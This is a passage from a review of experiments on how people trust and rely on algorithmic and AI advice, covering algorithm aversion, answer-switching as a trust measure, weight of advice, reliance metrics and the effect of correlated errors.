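In the first two experiments, seeing four failures had a much larger effect than seeing four successes. But about 90% of students without feedback switched anyway, so successes could hardly have raised the rate further. In the third experiment, students were much surer of their initial judgement, and far fewer switched without feedback. Four successes moved these students about as much as four failures did, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Still, the greater effect of failures in the first two experiments may come largely from the choice of question. A researcher who measures trust by switching will find a larger effect from failures if nearly everyone switches without feedback, and from successes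 if hardly anyone does.

### Avoiding algorithms after seeing them err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people judge machines' failures too harshly. It reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, the task was to predict past business students' class rank from their application data. Some participants began by seeing fifteen of a statistical model's forecasts with the true results, some made fifteen forecasts of their own, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. Other studies asked people to rank American states by number of airline passengers, or to choose between the model and another participant.

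The model made smaller errors than people did in every study, and in the airline task people's errors were nearly twice as large. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than those who hadn't. Of those who saw both the model's forecasts and human ones, 83% saw the model do better. Even they tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference wasn't significant in one study. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, whereas seeing a person perform significantly lowered confidence in that person in only one.

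Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people abandon an algorithm more readily than a person who makes the same mistake. But people also expected more of the algorithm at first, so errors should have lowered their opinion of it more. The table compares what people expected with how well the forecasters did. In these two studies, the human forecasts were the participants' own.

| | Expected by people who had seen no forecasts | Expected by people who had seen only that forecaster | Actual |
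|---|---|---|---|
| Model, students: forecasts within five percentiles | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Own forecasts, students: within five percentiles | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| Model, airlines: states ranked perfectly, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Own forecasts, airlines: states ranked perfectly, out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

In the airline task, experience halved what people expected of the model and of themselves. In the student task, people's opinion of the model fell further but still ended well above its actual performance. They were therefore correcting an overestimate, and they didn't correct it enough. These results don't suggest that people overreacted to the model's errors.

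The choices are harder to defend. People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in both forecasters, yet most chose the human. In the larger airline study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at people who thought the model would make perfect predictions more often than they would. Of those who hadn't seen it perform, 63% bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. People who hadn't seen it perform probably thought it was better by a wider margin, so the gap may not show an aversion beyond a change in belief. The choices still cost people money. In the first study, people's own forecasts earned them an average of $1.38, and the model's would have earned them $1.78.

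### Replications and identical mistakes

Recent experiments haven't always found this aversion. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, report two preregistered studies in which feedback showed participants that an algorithm was good but not perfect. Everyone saw the same advice under different labels. They had planned to test whether a mixture of human and algorithmic advice would overcome the aversion, but participants showed no aversion and discounted the advice less if they thought it came at least partly from an algorithm.

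Their result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one, because they used the judge-advisor design, in which people can move part of the way towards the advice. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one forecaster for all the paid forecasts, so someone who thought the model about as good as themselves might still use only their own forecasts. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) also found no preference for human answers when people evaluated answers to economic questions, but that experiment didn't test how people react after seeing errors.

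The evidence of a double standard is better when people judge a single described mistake. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 594 people about a college that tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm. The officer or algorithm had to identify thirty students who would fail to graduate, and missed sixteen of them. People rated how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were, both from 1 to 6, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

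When people read that officers normally did the job, they rated their disapproval of the algorithm's mistake at 5.01 and of the officer's at 4.23. When they read that algorithms normally did it, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank mostly because people judged the officer more harshly. Tariq and colleagues see this as a bias against whichever option is less usual. However, someone can disapprove of a mistake more strongly without expecting more mistakes in future.

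### The same record from an AI, a person or dice

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested expectations more directly. They recruited 900 people and analysed 810, leaving out the fastest and slowest. Each person saw 24 records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided after each record whether to count on the ninth being a success. Some people read that the records came from an AI's predictions of share prices, others from a person's predictions, and the rest from dice rolls that had to beat an unknown number. All three groups saw the same records, and every mostly successful record had a counterpart with the successes and failures swapped.

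People counted on success more often after a good record than after the same record with successes and failures swapped. The average difference was 0.608 for human forecasters, 0.560 for AI and 0.296 for dice. Herold and colleagues conclude that people react most strongly to humans, but the evidence for a difference between humans and AI is weak. That difference was significant in a regression on individual decisions but not in a direct comparison of each person's average reaction. The regression accounts for differences in people's general optimism but not in how strongly they react to a record, which can make a difference between groups look more certain than it is.

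In this experiment, failures did not move people more than successes did. With AI and human forecasters, people counted on a ninth success about 80% of the time after mostly successful records and slightly over 20% of the time after mostly unsuccessful ones, so both kinds of record moved them about thirty points from an even split. People should react this way if they expect a forecaster of share prices to be right about half the time, since p/(1 − p) is then 1. They also paid little attention to whether the successes came early or late. With dice, people were less likely to count on another success when the successes had come late, as if they thought a run of luck had to end.

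After the 24 records, participants learned how well they had done and chose whether one last record would come from an AI or a person. About 82% of those who had seen only dice chose the AI, as did 82% of those who had seen human records, but only 57% of those who had seen AI records did. The same mixture of successes and failures seems to have reduced the appeal of the AI but not of human forecasters, much as Dietvorst and colleagues found. High expectations of AI would explain this, because a record of about 50% disappoints only people who expected better. Some participants may have just wanted a change from the AI, but a general wish for variety should also have made those who had seen human records less likely to choose a human, and they chose one about as often as those who had seen only dice.

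## Whether a changed answer shows trust

Researchers who infer trust from changed answers assume that someone who revises more trusts the model more. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) had 167 Mechanical Turk workers predict Portuguese pupils' grades, see a neural network's prediction and answer again. They measured each worker's trust in the network as the distance between the two answers, which they acknowledge greatly simplifies a complex idea. They prefer this measure to questionnaires because people's ratings depend on how they see themselves and on which answer they think sounds good.

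The assumption rests on a sound argument. Under the earlier formula for switching, believing that a model is more accurate can only make people readier to switch, provided that their confidence in their own answer stays the same. The experimental evidence mostly supports this. People switch more often when a model has a good record or a high stated accuracy, and the speed-dating workers' trust ratings were consistent with their switching. Inferring trust from a changed answer is harder, because other factors, such as people's confidence in their own answers, often differ too.

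The main result from Shafti and colleagues was that workers' errors fell significantly on the second answer if the network was accurate, but not if it was inaccurate. This doesn't settle whether a changed answer shows trust, because a worker who moved a third of the way towards every prediction, good or bad, could easily produce the same result.

### Ratings and following in the glass factory

The most striking numbers supporting the assumption come from the glass factory, where participants rated their trust in a monitor after every outcome. Yu and colleagues correlated these ratings with the reliance score for each of the three imperfect monitors.

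| Monitor's accuracy | Correlation over all trials | Correlation from about trial 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.977 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.673 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.92 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that once trust has settled, we can infer it from people's behaviour without asking them. A system could then respond to a drop in trust as it happens, for example by handing control back to the user.

Each correlation compares two curves, the average rating of all 21 participants and their average reliance score. Yu and colleagues calculated both over a moving window of ten trials. This gives 21 points for each monitor, but its thirty trials contain only three windows that don't overlap.

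Ratings of the worst monitor and reliance on it both fell steadily, and any two measures that fall steadily correlate strongly. Their correlation of 0.977 therefore isn't good evidence of a connection, since interest in the task would have given a similar correlation if it had faded at the same pace. The correlation of 0.06 for the 90% monitor isn't good evidence against a connection either, because ratings and reliance were both high and had little room to vary.

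From trial 19 onwards there are only about seven points for each monitor, and each point shares nine of its ten trials with the next. Two unrelated series of random numbers, smoothed in this way over so few points, will typically have a correlation about 0.5 above or below zero, so a single value of 0.76 is unremarkable. Three high positive values are harder to attribute to luck, but they describe small fluctuations in ratings that, according to Yu and colleagues, had already settled.

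Group averages also can't show that the people who lost trust were the ones who followed fewer recommendations. Suppose one person's trust rating falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but he keeps following every recommendation. Another person's rating stays at 0.8, but she goes from following every recommendation to following 60% of them. The average rating falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the average share of recommendations followed falls from 100% to 80%, although neither person's rating and behaviour changed together.

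*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compares individuals' trust ratings with how often they followed an AI's suggestions. The study analysed data from 199 Mechanical Turk workers, who were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time made suggestions. When deciding which ingredient to remove, people who gave higher trust ratings followed the AI's wrong suggestions significantly more often, but did not follow its correct suggestions significantly more often. For the full decision, including the replacement, trust ratings were not significantly related to how often people followed either correct or wrong suggestions.

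The difference may arise because people often agree with a correct suggestion based on what they already know. Agreement with a wrong suggestion is better evidence of influence, though two people can make the same mistake independently. What people say about a model can also differ completely from what they do, as it did for the students who got no feedback in the conversation experiments.

### Other reasons for changing an answer

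Several things besides trust can make people change an answer, and each needs its own control.

| Possible cause of the change | Control |
|---|---|
| Low confidence in the first answer | Ask how sure people are before they see the recommendation, and compare people who are equally sure |
| A persuasive argument | Show some people the same recommendation without reasons |
| Reconsideration | Give some people a second look without advice |
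| The pull of any answer on the screen | Show some people a recommendation that they know is random |
| A wish to please the experimenter | Hide the purpose of the study and pay for accuracy |
| Saving effort | Make keeping an answer take as much work as changing it |
| Chance | Have some people answer twice without advice, and count changes in every direction |

Low confidence matters most, because random assignment doesn't always rule it out as the reason people change their answers. Randomly assigned groups should start out equally confident, but what researchers then show them may make one group less confident than another. Seeing their own scores may have had this effect on workers in the speed-dating experiments. Tsuchiya and Baba asked people to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice, so people who started out equally confident can be compared.

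Many researchers don't include a condition in which people reconsider their answers without advice. In *Are you sure?*, Burkart, Robert and Huber had 80 workers predict pupils' grades and then revise their predictions after seeing a model's. All four groups improved, but all four received advice, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again rather than from the advice.

*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) did include a group that received no advice. Students in this group estimated the distances between European capitals twice. Over the main twenty trials, their first estimates were off by 70% on average and their second by 71%. Thinking again evidently didn't help, so it probably contributed little to the improvement that Burkart and colleagues found. But average error doesn't measure how often people changed their answers,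 and someone who changes answers at random may be no more wrong than before.

A random recommendation is a useful comparison because people adjust their estimates even towards advice that researchers have told them is useless, which psychologists explain by anchoring. Suppose 10% of people change from yes to no on a second look, 18% do so after seeing a coin toss come up no, and 40% after seeing a model recommend no. The difference of roughly 22 percentage points between the model and the coin toss can then be attributed to the belief that the model's recommendation is informative, along with any other causes that the coin toss doesn't share, such as a persuasive explanation. Researchers must tell people that the random recommendation comes from a coin toss, because if people think it comes from the model, their switching may reflect trust in the model.

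To test the effect of an argument, researchers have to keep the recommendation the same. The conversation experiments nearly did this by giving some students only a hint, and far fewer of those students switched. Burkart and colleagues compared a simple model that workers could understand with a more complex one they could not, and found that workers didn't use the simple model's advice more. The simple model's predictions were off by an average of 4.64 points on a twenty-point scale, compared with 2.90 for the complex one. Workers may have liked being able to see how the simple model worked but held back from using its advice because it was less accurate.

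People can often guess why a researcher is showing them an AI's answer, so it is difficult to rule out that they change their own answers to please the researcher. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants to select the features that each AI had highlighted, to make sure they read the advice. This is a sensible check, but it may also suggest that they ought to use the advice. Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to ignore such hints. The speed-dating workers switched about as much with a bonus as without one, which is mild evidence that politeness wasn't the main cause there.

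The wish to save effort can lead people either to accept a recommendation or to ignore it. If the recommendation appears with the question, accepting it saves them the work of finding an answer. If they have already answered, it is usually easier to leave the answer alone. A participant who wants to avoid effort would therefore seem trusting in the first kind of experiment and distrustful in the second.

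### Trusting a model without changing an answer

People who trust a model may still keep their own answer because they are very sure of it or are reluctant to reopen a question they have settled.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that professionals rarely revised their decisions. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined forty X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eight of them made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and then changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions, equivalent to 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues mention several reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision, including the effort already spent on it and a tendency to look for evidence that confirms it.

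The radiologists may also have had good reason to keep their answers. The majority of an earlier panel of radiologists had judged only 52% of the AI's flagged findings to be present. The share was probably lower among those that a radiologist had looked for and not seen. A radiologist could therefore find the AI useful and still reject most of its additions.

People may also have been influenced by a model's advice before the researcher records their first estimate. Suppose a student would have put a distance at 600 km, but has learned from earlier trials that the model's figures are much higher than hers. She now starts at 900 km, sees advice of 1,000 km and moves to 930 km. Her weight of advice is 0.3, although the model's influence has moved her 330 km of the 400 km between the estimate she would have given without it and the advice.

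Schultze and colleagues found that most of the benefit of advice was already present in people's initial judgements, before they saw the advice for that estimate. In their first experiment, with 189 students, some received estimates from a single earlier participant, some from a different one each time, and some received none. By the main trials, the final estimates of students who received advice were wrong by 43% on average, 28 percentage points less than the estimates of students who did not. Only five of those points came from revising an estimate after seeing the advice for it. The other 23 points, or 83% of the improvement, were already present in the initial judgements.

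That percentage depends on the group without advice, in which a few people made enormous errors. Compared with their own earlier performance, the students who received advice had about 15 points less error in their first estimates, and revision removed another five. By this comparison, learning accounts for about three quarters of the improvement.

In a second experiment, 132 students estimated the weights of objects such as a hammer and an umbrella. They knew whether their advisor had ranked first, 31st or last out of 61 people. Initial judgements were significantly better than without advice when the advisor had ranked first or 31st, but not when the advisor had ranked last. Students therefore seem to have learned selectively. But they did not necessarily trust the better advisors very much, since someone may need only a few plausible figures to learn roughly what a hammer weighs.

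Researchers can prevent this by collecting all the initial judgements before anyone sees advice, as in the experiment with New York apartments. But then they can't observe how people's reliance changes as they learn about the model.

### Whether asking first changes the behaviour

To count revisions, researchers have to ask for an initial judgement before showing the recommendation, and asking for it may change how people use the recommendation. Outside the laboratory, people often see the recommendation together with the question. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* calls the first arrangement sequential and the second concurrent.

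In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), some people made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. According to Fogliato and colleagues, this slightly improved the final predictions. The improvement doesn't show whether people followed the algorithm more or less, since either could help, depending on in which cases they did it.

*To Trust or to Think* gives more direct evidence. Some people saw the AI's suggestion at once, while others answered first, waited thirty seconds for it, or had to ask for it. When the AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient, people who saw the suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the other three groups together. Average trust ratings were 3.91 and 3.72 out of 5, not a significant difference. The three delayed arrangements didn't differ significantly from one another,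 so the 16-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of having people answer first. Still, changing when people saw the advice clearly affected their behaviour and had at most a small effect on their ratings. Trust ratings fell significantly only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Fogliato and colleagues isolated the effect of asking radiologists for their own answers before showing them the AI's. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray, and they reported 71% of the findings it flagged. The eight who had to answer first reported 65%. About four points of that came from revisions, so they had reported roughly 61% before they saw the AI's findings. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the AI added about ten points when radiologists saw its findings with the X-ray and four when they saw them after answering.

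The AI marked a finding with a red triangle if it estimated the probability at 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who answered before seeing the triangles reported 25% and 40%. The triangles can't explain much of the second increase, because those radiologists hardly revised their answers, so they probably don't explain all of the first increase. The evidence that asking radiologists for their own answer first lowers their reliance on the AI is only suggestive, because the study had just nineteen participants and used a lenient test (a one-sided p-value of 0.07 for the flagged findings).

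Other experiments found that the timing of advice made little difference. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, recruited 60 people to classify distorted pictures with advice shown at once and 75 to do it with advice shown after an initial judgement. Each person received advice from one of three AI classifiers. People's accuracy with the three classifiers was 57%, 62% and 68% when the advice came at once, and 56%, 61% and 65% when it came later. People also did equally well with either order in the deepfake experiment mentioned earlier.

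Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, showed 86 people pairs of photographs and asked whether both were of the same person. In one condition, the AI's prediction appeared with the photographs. In another, people answered first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted their answer, in which case they switched 44% of the time. Over all trials, their final answers matched the AI's prediction about 91% of the time, compared with 89% when it appeared with the photographs. In trials where people saw a correct prediction, they agreed with it less often if they had answered first, but this comparison is misleading because those who had answered first saw predictions only where they already disagreed.

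These experiments differ in what people had to do after the advice appeared. Kokje and colleagues required a second answer, as did Tejeda and colleagues. The radiologists could move on without revising their answers, and revising meant going back over an X-ray with 33 findings. This difference could explain much of the gap between switching in 5% of disagreements and in 44%, although the radiologists' expertise may also have contributed. Researchers comparing trust across studies should therefore check whether people had to answer again.

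### Estimating reliance as a hidden quantity

Asking people for their own answer before showing them advice may alter their behaviour, so it would help to estimate how often they switch without asking them first. Tejeda and colleagues do this with a statistical model that estimates what each person would have answered alone. In the version of their experiment that showed the advice immediately, each person classified 64 pictures without the AI and 192 with it, choosing from sixteen categories such as cat, clock and truck.

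The inputs are the answers and confidence ratings (low, medium or high), the correct categories, and the AI's recommendations and confidence. The first step uses the pictures that people classified without help. If q is the probability that a given person would get a given picture right alone, then

log[q / (1 − q)] = discrimination × ability − difficulty

Each person has an ability, and each picture has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates able people from less able ones. Because many people classify the same picture without help, the model can estimate q even for someone who saw that picture only with the AI's advice. A further equation links q to confidence by adding random noise to q and comparing the result with each person's own thresholds for low, medium and high confidence.

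The second step assumes that people keep their own answer if the AI agrees with it, and otherwise switch to the AI's with probability s. When the AI is right, the probability that a person chooses its answer is

q + (1 − q) × s

This is the earlier formula for the agreement fraction, with an estimate in place of the recorded initial judgement. If someone would be right 60% of the time alone but chooses the AI's correct answer 80% of the time, then 0.8 = 0.6 + 0.4 × s, and s is 0.5. When the AI is wrong, the formula is

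w + (1 − w) × s, where w = (1 − q)/15

Here w is the chance that the person makes the same mistake as the AI, if mistakes are spread evenly over the fifteen wrong categories.

The method gives a value of s for each combination of the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the classifier, both for the average participant and for each individual. People switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when the classifier was more accurate. In the other version of the experiment, Tejeda and colleagues could observe switching directly, and participants showed the same broad pattern. This supports the method well, though the exact rates differed somewhat.

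The model depends on strong assumptions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* also assumes that people can make their own prediction and consult the AI before deciding. Someone who glances at the AI's answer and never studies the picture has no independent answer to keep or abandon. Tejeda and colleagues further assume that seeing advice doesn't change how well people see the picture, that nobody switches to a third answer, and that s stays constant throughout the session. The last assumption is doubtful because participants saw the correct answer after every trial and could learn how good the AI was.

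Assuming that mistakes are spread evenly can also make the estimate of s too high. Suppose a blurred picture of a cat looks like a dog to both people and the AI, so that someone with a q of 0.6 would call it a dog 20% of the time without help. If this person agrees with the AI's wrong answer 30% of the time, the true s is 0.125. With evenly spread mistakes, the person would say dog only 2.7% of the time without help, so the model estimates s at 0.28 because it counts some of the shared error as reliance.

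Even a perfect estimate of s would measure reliance rather than trust, because it allows for the person's confidence but not for the wish to please or to save effort. Researchers also can't work out from switching alone both how confident a person was and how accurate they thought the AI was. For example, someone who is 70% sure of their answer and thinks the AI is 80% accurate should give a contradictory recommendation a 63% chance of being right, and so should someone who is 60% sure and thinks the AI is 72% accurate. Tejeda and colleagues can allow for confidence only because people rated theirs on pictures they classified alone.

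Later models relax some of these assumptions. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* criticizes earlier models for treating reliance as a calculation of costs and benefits, since feelings such as trust may also drive it. It takes a Markovian approach, in which a person's state changes from one step to the next. *Mix and Match* replaces the average person with several types of people who use advice differently. The signal detection model in *Beyond AI advice* has a separate term for a person's general readiness to accept advice, whether right or wrong. This term is arguably closer to trust than a plain switching rate, but politeness would raise it too.

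Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026), in *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*, build on Tejeda and colleagues' model and say that its table of switching rates needs refining to explain unexpected results. They tested their version on the original data and on sonar analysts who decided whether images showed mines, with advice from two humans and an AI. They report that fairly simple models can predict what the analysts do. Good predictions would help a navy plan how to use such advice, but a model can predict that an analyst will follow the AI without showing that trust is the reason.

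## Telling justified changes from mistaken ones

A high switch fraction means that people often follow a model that disagrees with them, but not that doing so improves their decisions. On a yes-or-no question, a person who switches to the model's answer when the model is wrong gives up a correct answer. Such a question has eight possible outcomes, depending on whether the initial judgement was right, whether the advice was right, and whether the person kept or changed the answer.

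| Initial judgement | Advice | If the person keeps the answer | If the person changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong, a missed correction | Right, thanks to the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right, despite the advice | Wrong, misled by the advice |
| Right | Right | Right | Wrong, against the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right, against the advice |

The switch fraction counts the changes in both of the first two rows, although those in the first row correct a mistake and those in the second create one.

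### Separate ratios for good and bad advice

Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that researchers score these two rows separately. Campagner and colleagues give their formulas, which in words are:

relative AI reliance = (wrong answers changed to match correct advice) / (all wrong answers contradicted by correct advice)

relative self-reliance = (right answers kept against wrong advice) / (all right answers contradicted by wrong advice)

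Person A in the earlier example disagreed with the model on eight of twenty trials and switched on three. Suppose the model was right on five of the eight, and compare A with a new person, C, who also switched three times.

| | Person A | Person C |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the model was right (5 trials) | 3 | 1 |
| Switches when the model was wrong (3 trials) | 0 | 2 |
| Switch fraction | 3/8 = 0.375 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
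| Relative AI reliance | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Relative self-reliance | 3/3 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Right final answers on the eight trials | 6 | 2 |

Both started with three right answers. A gained three more and C lost one, yet their switch fractions are equal.

Either ratio is easy to raise on its own. Someone who always switches scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. A person who switches on 30% of disagreements, whatever the quality of the advice, should score about 0.3 and 0.7. The ratios of anyone who can't tell good advice from bad will add up to about 1, so a researcher can test for this ability by checking whether the sum is above 1. A's ratios add up to 1.6 and C's to 0.53.

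*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why researchers need both measures. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-only explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The confidence intervals are very wide (0.3% to 32.9% for the rise and 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall), but the pattern suggests that examples mostly made people more willing to follow the model. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in words raised the overall share of appropriate responses by two to four percentage points. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain didn't come from people catching more of the AI's mistakes.

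Campagner and colleagues also propose two measures of harmful reliance. Automation bias is the odds that a person gives up a right answer for wrong advice, divided by the odds that the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice. Self-anchoring bias is the odds of a missed correction divided by the odds of an accepted one. They calculate the odds over all recommendations, so A's self-anchoring bias is (2/18)/(3/17), or 0.63, and C's is (4/16)/(1/19), or 4.75.

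They applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed on up to 81% of decisions, but in the study of MRI scans, self-anchoring bias was 6.94, meaning that clinicians missed far more corrections than they accepted. The score is less useful for individuals, because it is infinite for anyone who misses at least one correction and accepts none.

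### When a person should switch

All these scores depend on whether the person or the model turned out to be right, which the person didn't know when deciding. A change can be justified and still turn out badly. To judge the decision itself, we have to ask what the person had reason to believe.

Suppose someone is 60% sure that the answer is A, and an independent model that is right 80% of the time says B. By the earlier switching formula, the odds of A should fall from 1.5 to 0.375, which is a probability of 27%, so the person should switch to B. If they had been 90% sure of A, their confidence should fall only to 69%, and they should stay with A.

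Suppose the first person faces a hundred such disagreements, and that her 60% confidence is accurate each time. She should switch on all of them, and she will be right on about 73. On the other 27 she gives up a right answer, so her relative self-reliance is 0, although nobody with the same information could do better. She would also fail a strict score, listed by Campagner and colleagues, that counts reliance as appropriate only when both ratios are 1. Fok and Weld call this kind of measure "outcome-graded", as opposed to a "strategy-graded" one, which depends on whether following the model was the better bet.

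The rule to switch above 50% also assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If A means that a patient is ill, and missing the illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should order more tests whenever the probability of illness is above 20%. If the advice lowers her estimate from 60% to 27%, she would order the tests both before and after it, and a researcher who recorded only her decision might conclude that she had ignored the advice.

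### People misled by models that are usually right

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) measured how much incorrect recommendations mislead people. They asked 175 adults to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to say which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. The recommendations came from real neural networks, but the researchers chose the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong. Each person answered some questions with a recommendation and some without.

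| Share of right answers | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 59% | 72% |
| Correct recommendation | 91% | 90% |
| Wrong recommendation | 22% | 35% |

Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points on both tasks, even though most people answered correctly without help. Suresh and colleagues conclude that people trust recommendations when they shouldn't.

Much of this trust was reasonable, though, because the networks were right between 72% and 93% of the time on test images of the same kinds. If people had responded the same way to a network that was right 72% of the time, they would have got about 71% of the animals and 75% of the crowds right, better than they did alone. They did worse in the experiment because it contained many more wrong recommendations than the networks would normally make.

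The criticism is fairer when people had a visible reason to doubt the recommendation. Some wrong recommendations came with a dark or blurred photograph, or with low and nearly equal probabilities for both animals. People rejected these more often than other wrong recommendations, but still only 28% of the time for animals and 41% for crowds. Videos about the network's design, training data, accuracy and individual predictions didn't help people reject wrong recommendations. On the crowd task, people who had to watch all four videos followed the recommendations 8 percentage points more often than people who saw only the recommendation.

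The 19 participants who knew most about both mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong recommendations better than most other groups. Nobody earned more for right answers, so some people may have accepted the recommendations to save effort.

Wrong recommendations can mislead professionals too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

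### When people and models make the same mistakes

The switching rule so far assumes that the person and the AI make unrelated mistakes, but a radiologist and an AI may both misread the same shadow on an X-ray. This matters most when they agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, while two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI merely repeats the doctor's reading, however, the probability should stay at 6.5% after the second flag.

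Shared mistakes have a less obvious effect on disagreements. For example, a person might answer 60 out of a hundred questions correctly, and a model 80.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 56 |
| Only the model right | 32 | 24 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 16 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 48/56 = 86% | 56/72 = 78% |
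| Chance that the model is right when they disagree | 32/44 = 73% | 24/28 = 86% |

If the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement should reassure the person less, but their disagreement is a stronger reason to believe whichever of them is more accurate. When the model disagrees, the person who was 60% sure of A should now fall to 14% rather than 27%. Someone who was 90% sure should instead fall less, to 78% rather than 69%, if both are wrong on six questions in a hundred instead of the two we would expect by chance.

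Neither person should decide differently. If a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, the model is more likely to be right exactly when it is more accurate than the person on questions of that kind, whether or not they share mistakes.

It is hard to know how accurate a model is on a particular kind of question. A model may be right 80% of the time overall but only 55% of the time on blurred pictures that leave people 60% sure of their own answers. People should keep their own answers on those pictures, but someone who applies the overall figure to every question will switch too often on the hard ones.

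### The best weight on a number

For numerical answers, we can calculate how far a person should move. Suppose that the person's and the model's errors are independent and average out to zero, with variances σ²(person) and σ²(model). If the person gives the advice a weight w, the variance of the error in the final judgement is

(1 − w)² × σ²(person) + w² × σ²(model)

To find the weight that makes this smallest, we set its derivative with respect to w to zero:

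−2(1 − w) × σ²(person) + 2w × σ²(model) = 0

which gives

best weight = σ²(person) / [σ²(person) + σ²(model)]

In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) reach the same result by finding the true value that would make the two estimates most likely. If the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the model's 10, the best weight for the model's estimate is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. The person's less accurate estimate still deserves some weight because its errors partly cancel the model's.

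| What the person does | Weight of advice | Standard deviation of the final error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 0 | 20 |
| Moves about as far as people often do | 0.3 | 14.3 |
| Takes the average | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Overrates their own relative accuracy threefold | 0.57 | 10.3 |
| Adopts the advice | 1 | 10 |
| Uses the best weight | 0.8 | 8.9 |

In the fourth row, the person thinks the model's error variance is three quarters of their own, when it is really a quarter. Bednarik and Schultze examine misjudgements like this one because people rarely know exactly how much better or worse an advisor is. They find that weighting by perceived accuracy usually beats choosing one of the two estimates, even when people judge accuracy rather poorly. Averaging works better when the two are about equally accurate or the difference is hard to judge. Here the difference is large, so even a badly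 misjudged weight does better than an average.

If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

best weight = [σ²(person) − ρ × σ(person) × σ(model)] / [σ²(person) + σ²(model) − 2ρ × σ(person) × σ(model)]

If the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20, the model's have a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.5, the best weight on the recommendation is 1. The person's own estimate then adds nothing, so the best policy is to adopt the recommendation completely, even though this might look like blind trust.

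If the person is more accurate, with a standard deviation of 10 against the model's 20 and the same correlation, the best weight on the model's estimate is 0. Someone who assumes the errors are independent will use 0.2 instead, which raises the standard deviation of the final error from 10 to 10.6. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. The model's estimate is informative, but the person already has all the information in it and so counts that information twice.

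Amin and colleagues describe the effect of advice as the value of its new information minus the harm from using it badly. In their model, if people already have a moderate share of the AI's information and ignore the correlation between that information and the AI's advice, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and the AI helps only once it is good enough. If they already have most of the AI's information, they should work without it until it is good enough to decide alone. The result is theoretical and assumes that people never learn to use the AI better.

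### Following too often or in the wrong cases

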